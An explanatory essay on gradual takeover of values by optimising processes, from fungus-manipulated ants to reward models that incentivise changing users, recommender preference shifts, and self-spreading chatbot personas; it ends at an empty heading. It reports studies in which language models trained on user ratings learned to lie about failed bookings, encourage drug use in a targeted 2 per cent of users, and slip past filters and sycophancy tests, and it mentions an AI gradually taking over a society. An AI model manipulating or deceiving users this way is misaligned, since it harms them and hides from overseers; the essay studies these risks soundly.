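# Gradual takeover of a host's values by an optimising process, and how it could be detected and interrupted

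## What gradual takeover is

Gradual takeover is a slow change in what a person or an AI system values, driven by a process that benefits from the change. Each step is too small for the person or system to resist. The clearest cases of one thing steering another for its own benefit come from biology, and a well-studied one involves a fungus and an ant.

### A fungus and an ant

*Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* is a group of closely related fungi that infect carpenter ants. A spore sticks to a foraging worker, and the fungus grows through the ant's outer shell and multiplies inside its body. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes the last hours of infected ants in a Thai rainforest. These ants nest about 20 metres up in the canopy, but infected workers were found alone on low saplings, wandering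 without direction, and convulsions repeatedly made them fall to the ground. When the researchers put healthy ants on the forest floor, nearly all soon climbed back towards the canopy. Around noon the infected ants stopped wandering, bit into a vein on the underside of a leaf about 25 centimetres above the soil, and hung there until they died.

Healthy ants of this species never bite leaves. The bite helps only the fungus, which can't reproduce without growing a stalk out of the dead ant's head. The stalk needs time and humid air to grow, and in the nest other workers would soon carry the body away.

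Biologists only partly understand how the fungus does this. General sickness is a poor explanation, because less specialised fungi also destroy the tissues of living insects without producing such precise behaviour (de Bekker, Beckerson and Elya, 2021, *Mechanisms behind the Madness*). *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks* (Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found fungal cells throughout the bodies of biting ants but none in the brain, and concluded that the fungus controls the ant from the periphery, through its muscles. In Penn State's *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite*, one of the team compared the fungus to a puppeteer, but added that it may still alter the brain chemically. *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease* (Will, Attardo and de Bekker,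 2023) provides some indirect evidence for this. Ants infected in the laboratory mostly climbed and bit 21 to 27 days later, and showed changes in the raw materials of dopamine and related signalling chemicals, although the study did not detect dopamine itself.

The most direct link so far comes from a preprint, *The First of Us*, in which Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025) identified a small protein that the fungus secretes and injected it into healthy ants. The injected ants lingered near pads soaked in citronella (an insect repellent), touched other ants with their antennae less often, and clustered less with their nestmates. This helps explain why infected ants stop taking part in colony life, but it leaves the final bite largely unexplained.

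A clamped jaw and a dulled sense of smell change what the ant does and perceives, so it could end up on the same leaf without any change in whatever preferences it has. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, comes closer to changing a preference. According to the review *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts*, the parasite dulls rodents' instinctive fear of cats. An infected rodent can still move, but it seems to react differently to a cat. Gradual takeover concerns this kind of change, in what the host judges good or bad.

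### Process, host and evaluative state

An *optimising process* is anything that keeps selecting for some outcome, with or without intentions. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) describes the wider idea of an optimising system, which moves from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of end points, and continues to do so when something knocks it off course. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. Rolling billiard balls lack this property, because if someone nudges one, they will probably all come to rest somewhere else.

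Natural selection is the standard example of an optimising process without a mind behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists its requirements as variation in a population, some of it heritable, and a struggle for existence in which some variants survive and reproduce better. Fungi whose hosts died in good places left more spores, so selection could favour them without any planning. Some writers apply the same reasoning to text. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay on chatbot characters that spread from user to user, treats the underlying pattern of information as the parasite and the friendly character as a symptom.

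Training an AI system is another optimising process, one that people design. Often, a rule called the *reward function* gives the system's behaviour a score, the *reward*, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score rises when users rate an answer highly or come back the next day, training selects for whatever behaviour leads to high ratings and return visits.

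The *host* is the agent or person whose values change. Its *evaluative state* is what it judges with at a given time: its values, its goals and the beliefs they rest on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a close term, *cognitive state*, for everything that affects how a person evaluates an action, including emotions. The paper writes θ for that state and R_θ for the corresponding reward function, so the same action in the same situation can score high under one θ and low under another.

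In their example, a woman called Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises that satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. The assistant did well by her final θ but may have done badly by her initial θ, and arithmetic alone cannot decide which θ should count.

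*Value drift* is any cumulative change in a host's values, whatever the cause. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Value Drift* uses the term for both people and AI systems, and includes personal growth among the causes. *Gradual takeover* is the kind of value drift that an optimising process drives towards its own outcome, in steps the host does not resist.

### Two hosts

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. At each step the model reads its *context*, a text containing the operator's instructions, a record of what the agent has done so far and the output of its tools. Part of the agent's evaluative state is therefore in a text that grows during the task, and much of that text comes from sources other than the operator.

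*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *goal drift* for an agent's growing departure from the goal it started with. For example, suppose a company tells an agent to keep its software convenient for users, but the code is full of comments urging tighter security. The agent follows the instruction at first. Two hundred steps later it is sacrificing convenience whenever it can, though no single edit looks like a rejection of the instruction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that violations of this general kind tend to increase as context accumulates.

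The other host is a person who talks with a chatbot every day. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, describe someone who begins by using an AI system to explore arguments and ends by sharing AI-supported political claims in public without verifying them. The person's standard for what needs checking has changed. They define drift as a "gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline condition", and they suspect that both user and system contribute to the narrowing of views from the start, because users ask questions that already lean one way and the system tends to agree with them. Their paper proposes a framework but does not test it, so the example illustrates what such a change would look like but is not evidence of how common it is.

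### Four conditions

Gradual takeover needs four things to hold together.

1. **A process selects for some outcome.** The outcome may be spores, user ratings or copies of a text. Without selection the host may still change, but nothing steers the change.
2. **The host's evaluative state can change.** Experience, argument and company change a person's. Training changes an AI system's, and so, within a single task, does its context. A spending limit that separate software enforces on an agent is out of reach of both the conversation and the agent's opinions.
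3. **The change helps the selected outcome.** Alice's assistant scored better once she stopped worrying. Had her satisfaction come out the same whichever way her values moved, training would have had no reason to push them anywhere.
4. **Each step is smaller than what the host would resist.** Suppose a person would balk at any sudden shift of more than 5 points on a 100-point scale of some opinion. Thirty shifts of 2 points carry her 60 points, and she balks at none of them, because she measures each one from where she now stands.

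Even where all four hold, something else may have changed the host's values. Alice might have lost interest in healthy food because she changed jobs. To call the change a takeover, we have to show that it would not have happened, or would have taken a different direction, if the process had been selecting for a different outcome. An experimenter can sometimes check this for a training procedure by altering the reward and running it again, but nobody can check it for one person and one year of conversations.

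A change that meets these conditions is not necessarily bad, since it could leave a person better off by the standards she held at the start.

The ant is only a partial match. Its case clearly involves selection and benefit, but nobody has shown that the ant's preferences change, and a convulsion that throws it off a leaf is hardly a step the ant allows. The coding agent, at least as described above, fails to match for a different reason. If earlier programmers wrote the comments with no thought of the agent, then it has drifted without being taken over. The case would be different if someone planted comments, watched which ones swayed the agent and wrote more of those.

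### What falls outside

Random drift has no selected outcome. Flint's program suggests a way to distinguish it from optimisation, which is to push the host back towards where it began. If an optimising process is still running, the host should head again for the place it was pushed from, whereas under random drift it has no particular tendency to return there. A second clue is how unlikely the end point would be by chance. The wiki entry *Optimization* measures this as the base-two logarithm of one over the probability, so a one-in-a-million result represents about 20 bits of optimisation. If a thousand users of the same chatbot separately arrive at the same rare opinion, chance is a poor explanation, but a shared news source might account for it.

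In coercion, the host acts against values it still holds. An employee who signs a false statement under threat knows what she is doing and hates it, and she will probably say so once the threat is gone. The host resists from the start but fails. An ant with its jaws locked on a leaf vein seems closer to a coerced host than to one whose values have changed.

Deception is harder to distinguish from takeover, because beliefs are part of the evaluative state. In clear cases of deception, a host with intact values acts on a false belief about a particular fact. If the assistant had told Alice that fried chicken was good for her heart, she would still have cared about her heart, and she would have been angry to learn the truth. Correcting the false belief undoes the damage. After a takeover, the correction does little, since Alice may know exactly what fried chicken does and no longer mind. Some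 cases fall in between, where false beliefs accumulate until a person's values depend on them. If a chatbot persuades a man, lie by lie, that his family despises him, he may stop loving them, and a single correction will not restore his love.

A sudden seizure of control is not a gradual takeover, because the change happens in one large step. Someone who breaks into a company's system and replaces an agent's instructions changes what the agent pursues all at once, and anyone who compares the old and new instructions will see the change. An AI system could also take over a society suddenly, by grabbing physical power, or gradually. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a gradual case, in which an AI builds broad human support and shifts cultural values over time. People might vote for this even if they would fight a sudden takeover.

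### Monitors, references and false alarms

If the host lets every step pass, someone or something else has to notice the change. A *monitor* is a person or procedure that compares a host with a *reference* and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set threshold. An old friend can be a monitor, and so can a program that asks an AI agent the same questions every hour.

A *fixed* reference, such as a dated record of what a person believed or a frozen copy of a model, does not change. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) uses one to study language models that play personas (characters) with assigned values. It compares each persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history, which includes those two conversations and so makes any drift look a little smaller than it was. A *moving* reference is the host's own recent past, such as last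 week's conversations.

The choice matters a great deal when change is slow. Suppose the person who shifts by 2 points at a time does so once a day. Over a month, a monitor that compares her with the previous day measures 2 points each day, while one that compares her with a record from the first day measures 60 by the end. The drawback of the fixed record is that people and agents also change for ordinary reasons, and after a few years almost anybody will differ from an old record of themselves.

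That produces *false alarms*, which go off when nothing is wrong. The *false-alarm rate* is how often this happens. A daily check with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will trouble a healthy person three or four times a year, which she might put up with. Run on a million healthy users, the same check gives 10,000 false alarms a day, and someone has to look into each of them or start ignoring them. A higher threshold reduces the number of false alarms but allows a larger change to happen before the alarm goes off.

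## How rewards can teach a system to change its user

An *influence incentive* is a feature of a system's objective that rewards changing the host more than serving the host as it is. Alice's assistant had one, though nobody told it to change how she felt about food. A designer can sometimes find such an incentive before training by analysing the task by hand, provided the task description allows the user's values to change.

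### A decision process with a changeable user

Researchers usually describe the task of a trained system as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores what happened. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the *horizon* H. The same reward function applies at every step. That suits a board game, but when the reward represents a person's opinion of the system, using a fixed function means assuming that her standards never change.

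Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* has five parts:

- **S** is the set of states the outside world can be in, and sₜ is its state at step t.
- **Θ** is the set of evaluative states the person can be in, and θₜ is hers at step t.
- **A** is the set of actions open to the system, and aₜ is the one it takes at step t.
- **T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)** is the probability that the world moves to sₜ₊₁ and the person to θₜ₊₁, given where both were and what the system did.
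- **R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)** is the reward that a person in evaluative state θ gives to that action and its result. There is one such function for every θ in Θ.

The new element is in T, where an action can change the person as well as the world. Because there are several reward functions, "total reward" is undefined until someone decides which θ scores each step. A programmer could treat θ as part of the world's state and return to an ordinary decision process, but would still have to make that choice. The most natural way to set up that process is to score each step by the person's θ at that moment.

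People change even without a system's influence, so the paper compares how a person's evaluative state develops under a given policy with how it develops under a policy that always does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it makes the person's evaluative state develop differently than it would under the do-nothing policy. This definition also covers side effects, because a policy can reliably change people even if the change brings it no reward. The definition is harder to apply to a news feed, which has to show something and so has no obvious way of doing nothing.

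### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's simplest example has one user, Bob, whose evaluative state is either natural or influenced, and an outside world that never changes. At each step the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which leaves him influenced, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100, but when influenced he scores doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy theories at +100.

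Suppose Bob's values at the time the system acts determine the score for each step. The first act of influence scores −100 because Bob is still in his natural state. Each later one scores +100 because he has already been influenced. Influencing him at every one of H steps therefore scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), in total, while doing nothing scores 10H.

| Horizon H | Doing nothing: 10H | Influencing at every step: 100(H − 2) |
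|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob earns more reward when 100(H − 2) exceeds 10H, which means H must be above about 2.2, or at least three steps. Mixed policies don't do better. Waiting a step before starting gains 10 but loses 100, and stopping partway reduces the reward by 100 because influenced Bob objects.

Bob's initial dislike of conspiracy theories protects him only for a while. If natural Bob scored them at −1,000, influence would total 100H − 1,100 and would be the highest-scoring option from the thirteenth step. He would be safe at every horizon only if his objection grew with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues consider letting him raise it, but influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep doing this indefinitely.

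The same numbers also describe an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman to get off the couch, which she is later glad it did. The mathematics can show that there is an incentive to change someone, but it doesn't determine whose preferences ought to count.

### Scoring by the present state or the initial one

The rule that makes influence pay in Bob's case is the *real-time reward*:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , with H terms in all.

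The subscript on R changes from term to term. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow this rule, because each click comes from the user as she is at the time.

Real-time reward can even favour a change that nobody wants. Suppose an unchanged user scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while a changed user scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer that the system do nothing, but the policy with the highest total reward influences the user at every step except the last, because a changed user scores both actions higher. Real-time reward adds up the scores from before and after the change as if they were on the same scale.

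The *initial reward* keeps the first judge throughout:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , again with H terms.

If Bob starts out natural, the best policy at any horizon is now to do nothing. But if the designers first asked Bob for his opinions after he had become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he happened to recover, it would push him back despite his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months may not free him, because someone who has been held in one state may sincerely ask to stay there.

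Scoring by the user's initial state doesn't even guarantee that the user will stay in that state. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that scores by this ambition motivates him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

Lock-in can also happen more gently, when an assistant's record of its user's values is out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this with the user's values, V, and the assistant's record of them, M. At each step, the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values, and the assistant's influence moves the user's values a fraction α of the way towards the record. Suppose a user changes her mind, with λ at 0.1 and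 α at 0.2, and nothing else influences her. The gap between V and M then shrinks by 30 per cent a step, and she ends up keeping λ/(α + λ), or one third, of her change.

The full model adds friends, random exploration and feedback from a changing society. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that an assistant whose influence stays at a fixed strength can stop people from adapting in time. The users are simulated points, and the equations assume that the assistant pulls on them. The model therefore describes what lock-in would do to people but gives no evidence that training produces it.

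### What a longer horizon does

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of Bob's case for real-time reward, under fairly strict conditions. The decision process must be finite, with no chance involved in its transitions. The person must have exactly two possible evaluative states. She leaves the first only if the system takes a particular action in a particular situation that it can reach, and she can never return. Some policy must also earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than any policy can earn by leaving her unchanged, with rewards judged by her evaluative state at the time.

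Under these conditions influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. The proof compares a one-off cost with a recurring gain. Reaching the situation and changing the person takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. After that the influencing policy gains, on average, at least some fixed margin ε per step, so its lead eventually exceeds any one-off cost. (Bob falls just outside the theorem, because doing nothing restores him, but the same arithmetic works.)

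The theorem gives no figure for how long is long enough. Its last condition fails if the changed person is harder to please than the original, in which case the system has nothing to gain from changing her.

A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives. A strategy that takes ten steps can't occur in a training run that ends after five, and one that has only just begun to produce rewards by the end may still earn less than ordinary good service. Other incentives exist only at short horizons. Clickbait raises clicks today but disillusions users later, so a system optimised one step ahead will serve it, while one optimised over a longer horizon may stop because of the later loss. The paper notes that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons, but warns that they could also make other strategies viable, such as encouraging addictive habits.

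Some kinds of influence increase reward only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence gives more total reward than leaving her alone only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Choosing a horizon therefore can't rule out influence in general, and a designer would have to know which kinds are possible in the system.

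### Early tests with recommender systems

An incentive to change users matters only if training leads the system to act on it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this happens with simulated users. Each user had a preference, represented as a direction in a plane, and picked items from a list that the recommender supplied. Users' preferences drifted towards ones they expected to be easier to satisfy, given what the recommender had been showing them. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them.

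They then trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step only. A second used *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial-and-error training, to maximise engagement over a whole sequence of interactions. A third used reinforcement learning too, but its objective also rewarded items that suited the user's initial preferences, and items that suited the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations. Averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, the totals were:

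| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Judged by engagement alone, the long-horizon recommender would have ranked first, but it served the users' original tastes worst. It shifted the whole group's tastes away from where they began and clustered them in one region. The next-step recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so looking only one step ahead did not make it harmless.

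The researchers say they chose the set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. Their experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can find a way to increase reward by shifting preferences when one exists, but it can't show how often one exists on real platforms.

### Language models trained on user feedback

A language model can learn to manipulate without any incentive to do so, by imitating manipulative text in its training data. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists this as the simplest route and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* as a second. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they approve of. Without constraints, such a system probably has an incentive to win approval by any means, including an authoritative tone that leads raters to accept wrong answers.

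Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the ratings come from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model. In each round, the model talked with users, all played by other language models, who gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A training method called KTO then made behaviour that was rated well more likely and behaviour that was rated badly less likely, and the next round used the updated model. The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations and lasted only one or two steps each.

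The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings:

- In therapy-style chats, users described an urge, for instance to take drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- In advice chats, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards.
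- In political chats, users revealed an opinion through the way they asked a question.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and violence, and it agreed with political views however extreme they were. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In the advice chats it left out the dangers of harmful actions, and far more users went on to take them. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed similar changes.

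In a second set of therapy chats, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging their urges, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when the first group was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their urges and behaved properly with everyone else. A small group is enough because the model can treat the two groups differently and get good ratings from both, whereas encouraging everybody would lose ratings from the other 98 per cent.

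The obvious fixes worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training mix, had little effect on the behaviour. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking chats this stopped the lying, but the model began steering users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores matched those of the original.

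Some of the models could write out their reasoning in private before answering. There they almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded the reasoning itself. This reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent, but it suggests that asking the model for its reasons would be a poor way to catch the problem.

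The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce manipulation, and that the manipulation can be selective. It doesn't show gradual takeover, because two steps are too few for a user's values to change much. The therapy model exploited an urge that the user already had, and the booking case was a plain lie. The advice chats come closest to takeover, because there the model changed what people decided to do, but the researchers call that set-up unrealistic.

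Another weakness is that the users were simulated, so the researchers determined how exploitable their ratings were. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users need to give exploitable ratings for the 2 per cent result to apply. They also cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which used human raters and found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answers.

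*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that models that learn repeatedly from their own outputs can become misaligned even when the material is harmless. One of its experiments continuously updates a model on feedback from simulated users, played by a frozen copy of the language model Qwen3 8B. The simulated users' instructions rule out the pressures that Williams and colleagues had built in. One kind of user likes clear and accessible explanations, another likes useful ones that are easy to follow, and both accept refusals without complaint. The host here is the AI system, since the misalignment is the model's own. The paper therefore doesn't test whether training teaches a model to manipulate users, but it does suggest that removing exploitable users may not be enough to keep the model itself stable.

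### Are real training horizons too short?

In Bob's case, influence increases the system's reward only after three steps. Training from human feedback typically scores one answer at a time, so a sceptic could accept the mathematics and still doubt that it applies to a chatbot.

Part of the reply is that raters score an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring everything by the person's final state. Under that rule, a single act of influence turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then gives it +100, while doing nothing scores 10. Influence therefore scores higher even over a horizon of one step. The results of the feedback experiments are consistent with this, since harmful behaviour appeared at horizons of one or two steps. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced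 no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to their training method, but the result so far doesn't support the idea that training over longer horizons makes chatbots more manipulative.

A system can also have a longer horizon than its training method suggests, even if it seems to make one decision at a time. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. Suppose a certain video tends to precede long sessions in the logs because it makes people want more like it. The recommender shows it more often and follows it with similar videos. Sessions after that video get even longer, and retraining on the new logs raises its predicted value again. According to Carroll and colleagues, repeating this process brings the recommender closer to the policy that long-horizon training would have found, if the predictions are accurate enough.

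Selection can also happen outside training. If a company runs two versions of an assistant for a month and keeps the one that retains more users, it is selecting for effects on users over that month, even if training rewarded each version only for single answers.

The objection still holds for the slowest changes. If the reward covers only one answer, or even one session, training can't reinforce a shift in values whose benefits appear only after a year. An incentive to influence users over that long arises only if someone measures a long-term outcome, such as whether users are still there months later, and uses it to train or choose the system. Recommenders have already been trained this way. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on training a very large short-video service for user retention.

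## Patterns that take over a host without intending to

In the training runs described so far, somebody chose the objective, even if nobody wanted the results. A new optimising process can also arise by accident inside an existing one. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, calls the new process a *daemon*. In its standard example, humans are daemons of natural selection, which eventually produced their brains. At first, the goals that human brains pursued went along with having children. Then people began to share ideas, and their goals diverged from reproduction.

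A later essay describes daemons (which it spells "demons") that, unlike human brains, can't make plans and are no more intelligent than a molecule.

### How a search can get trapped

*Demons in Imperfect Search* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a ball rolling down a hill. The ball represents *gradient descent*, the usual method of training AI systems. This method changes a system's settings in small steps, each in the direction that improves its score fastest. It uses only the slope at the current point, so a small bump can hide a steep drop just beyond it. Some bumps happen to deflect the ball along their own side. Where two bumps push in different directions, the ball follows one and leaves the other behind. Over a long descent, it ends up among the bumps that are best at holding it, and it slows drastically even though much lower ground is nearby.

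The essay describes the same sequence in very different places. Something exploits an imperfection in a search, and a feedback loop makes the exploitation steadily more effective.

- Chemical systems tend to move towards states with less usable energy, but energy barriers hold them back. Some molecules raise or lower those barriers. Early in the Earth's history, a few happened to do it in a way that produced more copies of themselves, and life developed from there.
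- Organisms usually pass on each of their two variants of a gene with equal probability, but some variants tilt the odds in their own favour. A gene on the Y chromosome that makes its carriers father mostly sons will spread, because every son inherits it. It can go on spreading until there are too few females for the species to survive.
- Companies try to make money, but managers approve whatever looks good to them. Some of the things they approve change how the company evaluates its work, and then looking good and making money come further apart.

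The company is the closest of these to gradual takeover, because its standard for judging actions changes. No manager has to plan this, since each can propose one sensible-looking change to the review process and sincerely approve of the result. The essay offers this only as an illustration, with no data from a real company.

### Tessellating Hills

Nine days after the essay appeared, a reader published a small mathematical model called Tessellating Hills, to see whether ordinary gradient descent could produce such a trap. The model has 17 coordinates, x₀ to x₁₆, and the search tries to make this function as small as possible:

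L(x) = −x₀ + ε · [x₁·s₁(x) + x₂·s₂(x) + … + x₁₆·s₁₆(x)]

The first term rewards the search for increasing x₀, without limit. Each s is a pattern of hills made by adding five random waves, and it repeats at regular intervals in every direction. The constant ε is 0.0025, so the hills are tiny at first. But each pattern is multiplied by its own coordinate, so pattern 7 matters more the further x₇ gets from zero. Its weight is 0.025 when x₇ is 10 and 0.25 when x₇ is 100.

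All the coordinates start at zero. At each step the search updates them by the rule

x ← x − 0.2 · (g/|g| + noise)

where g is the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest. Dividing g by its own length |g| makes the downhill part of every step equally long, however steep or gentle the slope. The noise is random and, on average, about as large as the downhill part.

Suppose the hills in pattern 7 happen to turn some of the movement along x₀ sideways, towards larger values of x₇. Pattern 7 then gains weight, so its hills grow and turn more of the movement sideways. A pattern that deflects the search in some other direction gets no such boost. In the published run of 5,000 steps, the search went through three phases:

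1. **Up to about step 2,500**, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered more or less at random.
2. **From about step 2,500 to step 4,000**, a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself and grew dramatically, though more slowly after step 3,500.
3. **After about step 4,000**, the search was stuck in a local valley and made no further progress, probably for good.

The reward for increasing x₀ stayed constant. But the hills also slope along x₀, and once they are tall enough, their slopes can cancel that reward.

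The published charts show a single run, and the model's creator admits that the model is contrived, because the rule that strengthens a pattern as the search moves in its direction is built in. Another reader reproduced the effect with only one sideways coordinate and suspected that the search was catching on the first ridge it met, with no competition between patterns. The model shows that a self-reinforcing trap can form in a very simple search, but it does not establish whether selection formed the trap or how often this happens in real training.

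The model also has no evaluative state that could change. The search uses the same L throughout, so when it gets stuck, L does not change to favour being stuck. The model illustrates how a pattern can capture a process, but taking over a host's values would need something more, like the altered review process in the company.

### Demons and local optima

Search algorithms often get stuck at a *local optimum*, a point better than everything close by but worse than something further away. In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked what makes a demon different. Wentworth replied that what matters is whether some process selects among traps, and that the shape of the trap makes no inherent difference. A ball that drops into the first deep pit it meets has found a local optimum. If ridges compete to steer the ball, and those that steer it well in one place tend to do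 so further on, the ball will systematically end up with the most effective ones. Wentworth would expect no demons on a surface of pure noise, where the hills in one place are unrelated to those in the next, but he could not specify what a landscape needs to produce them.

Kokotajlo's test case was EURISKO, an early AI program that invented and rated rules of thumb. One rule earned a high rating by inserting its own name as the creator of other useful rules. Kokotajlo expected that nothing would ever have displaced this rule, which would make it only a local optimum.

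Engineers have ways to escape local optima. Simulated annealing, for instance, sometimes accepts a step that makes the result worse. Wentworth expects demons to appear in any imperfect search, and their form to depend on what the search can and can't detect. But as another commenter pointed out, an algorithm can also return to a saved copy or start again somewhere else. A trap therefore wastes only computing time for an algorithm, while a person has no saved copy to return to.

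### Chatbot personas that spread

A piece of text can spread if it affects both chatbots and their users in ways that lead to its being copied. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) documents what may be a case of this. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and did so by hand in case AI tools distorted the results. When she published in September 2025, she had recorded 115 cases of users posting on behalf of a chatbot persona that claimed to be self-aware. She calls these Spiral Personas because many of them write at length about "the Spiral", a loosely defined symbol of consciousness and of unity among AI systems.

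The cases follow a rough sequence, though the order and speed vary. A user reports that ChatGPT has "awakened", sometimes after pasting in a prompt found online. Later the user introduces the persona on Reddit and posts less about earlier interests. The user and the persona then start a project together. Many pairs write *seeds*, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others make *spores*, fuller records that can restart a particular persona, even on another company's model. Some start online communities or campaign for AI rights, and some publish manifestos they hope will end up in future models' training data. In the most extreme cases, the AI writes nearly everything posted from the user's account.

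Seeds let the pattern spread without a planner. A seed survives only if it makes a chatbot produce text that leads the user to pass the seed on. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half brought out this kind of persona. The pairs do design and test their seeds on purpose, but Lopez thinks the overall pattern most likely emerged much as parasites do in nature, through personas that typically aren't malicious.

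Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, and then a surge at the start of April. The great majority began with GPT-4o, but OpenAI had released that model in May 2024, so its release can't explain the timing. She suspects that an update on 27 March caused the surge. OpenAI's notoriously flattering release of 28 April came too late to have started it. The feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats also came a few days too late, although users credit it with helping.

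### What public posts can't show

Lopez could find these people only because they posted, so her sample leaves out anyone who has the same kind of persona and tells nobody. It therefore can't show how often a persona leads its user to spread it. Lopez calls the move to a project "very consistent", but the non-profit CivAI has published another version of her report, *Parasitic AI*, and according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), about 30 per cent of the personas tracked there went on to organise a project. Even that figure may be too high for users in general, since people who start projects are easier to find.

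Lopez estimates that there are 2,000 to 10,000 cases in total, but says she is not at all confident of this and is not very organised about collecting data. If ChatGPT had about 800 million users, that would be between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000 of them.

She lists heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether such people are more susceptible or just more likely to post about it. Complete chat transcripts are also rare. In the one that seemed to her to cover the whole story, a seed brought out the persona at once, and the user said he started a project within about 24 hours of that. That is fast for a gradual takeover, but the transcript doesn't include his earlier chats, which might have shown a slower build-up.

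Posts are even weaker evidence of harm. Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms its user, and she judges that most of them do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. When a commenter asked what data supported this, she said it was her own assessment, conceded that she might have overstated it, and softened the text.

### A parasite made of text

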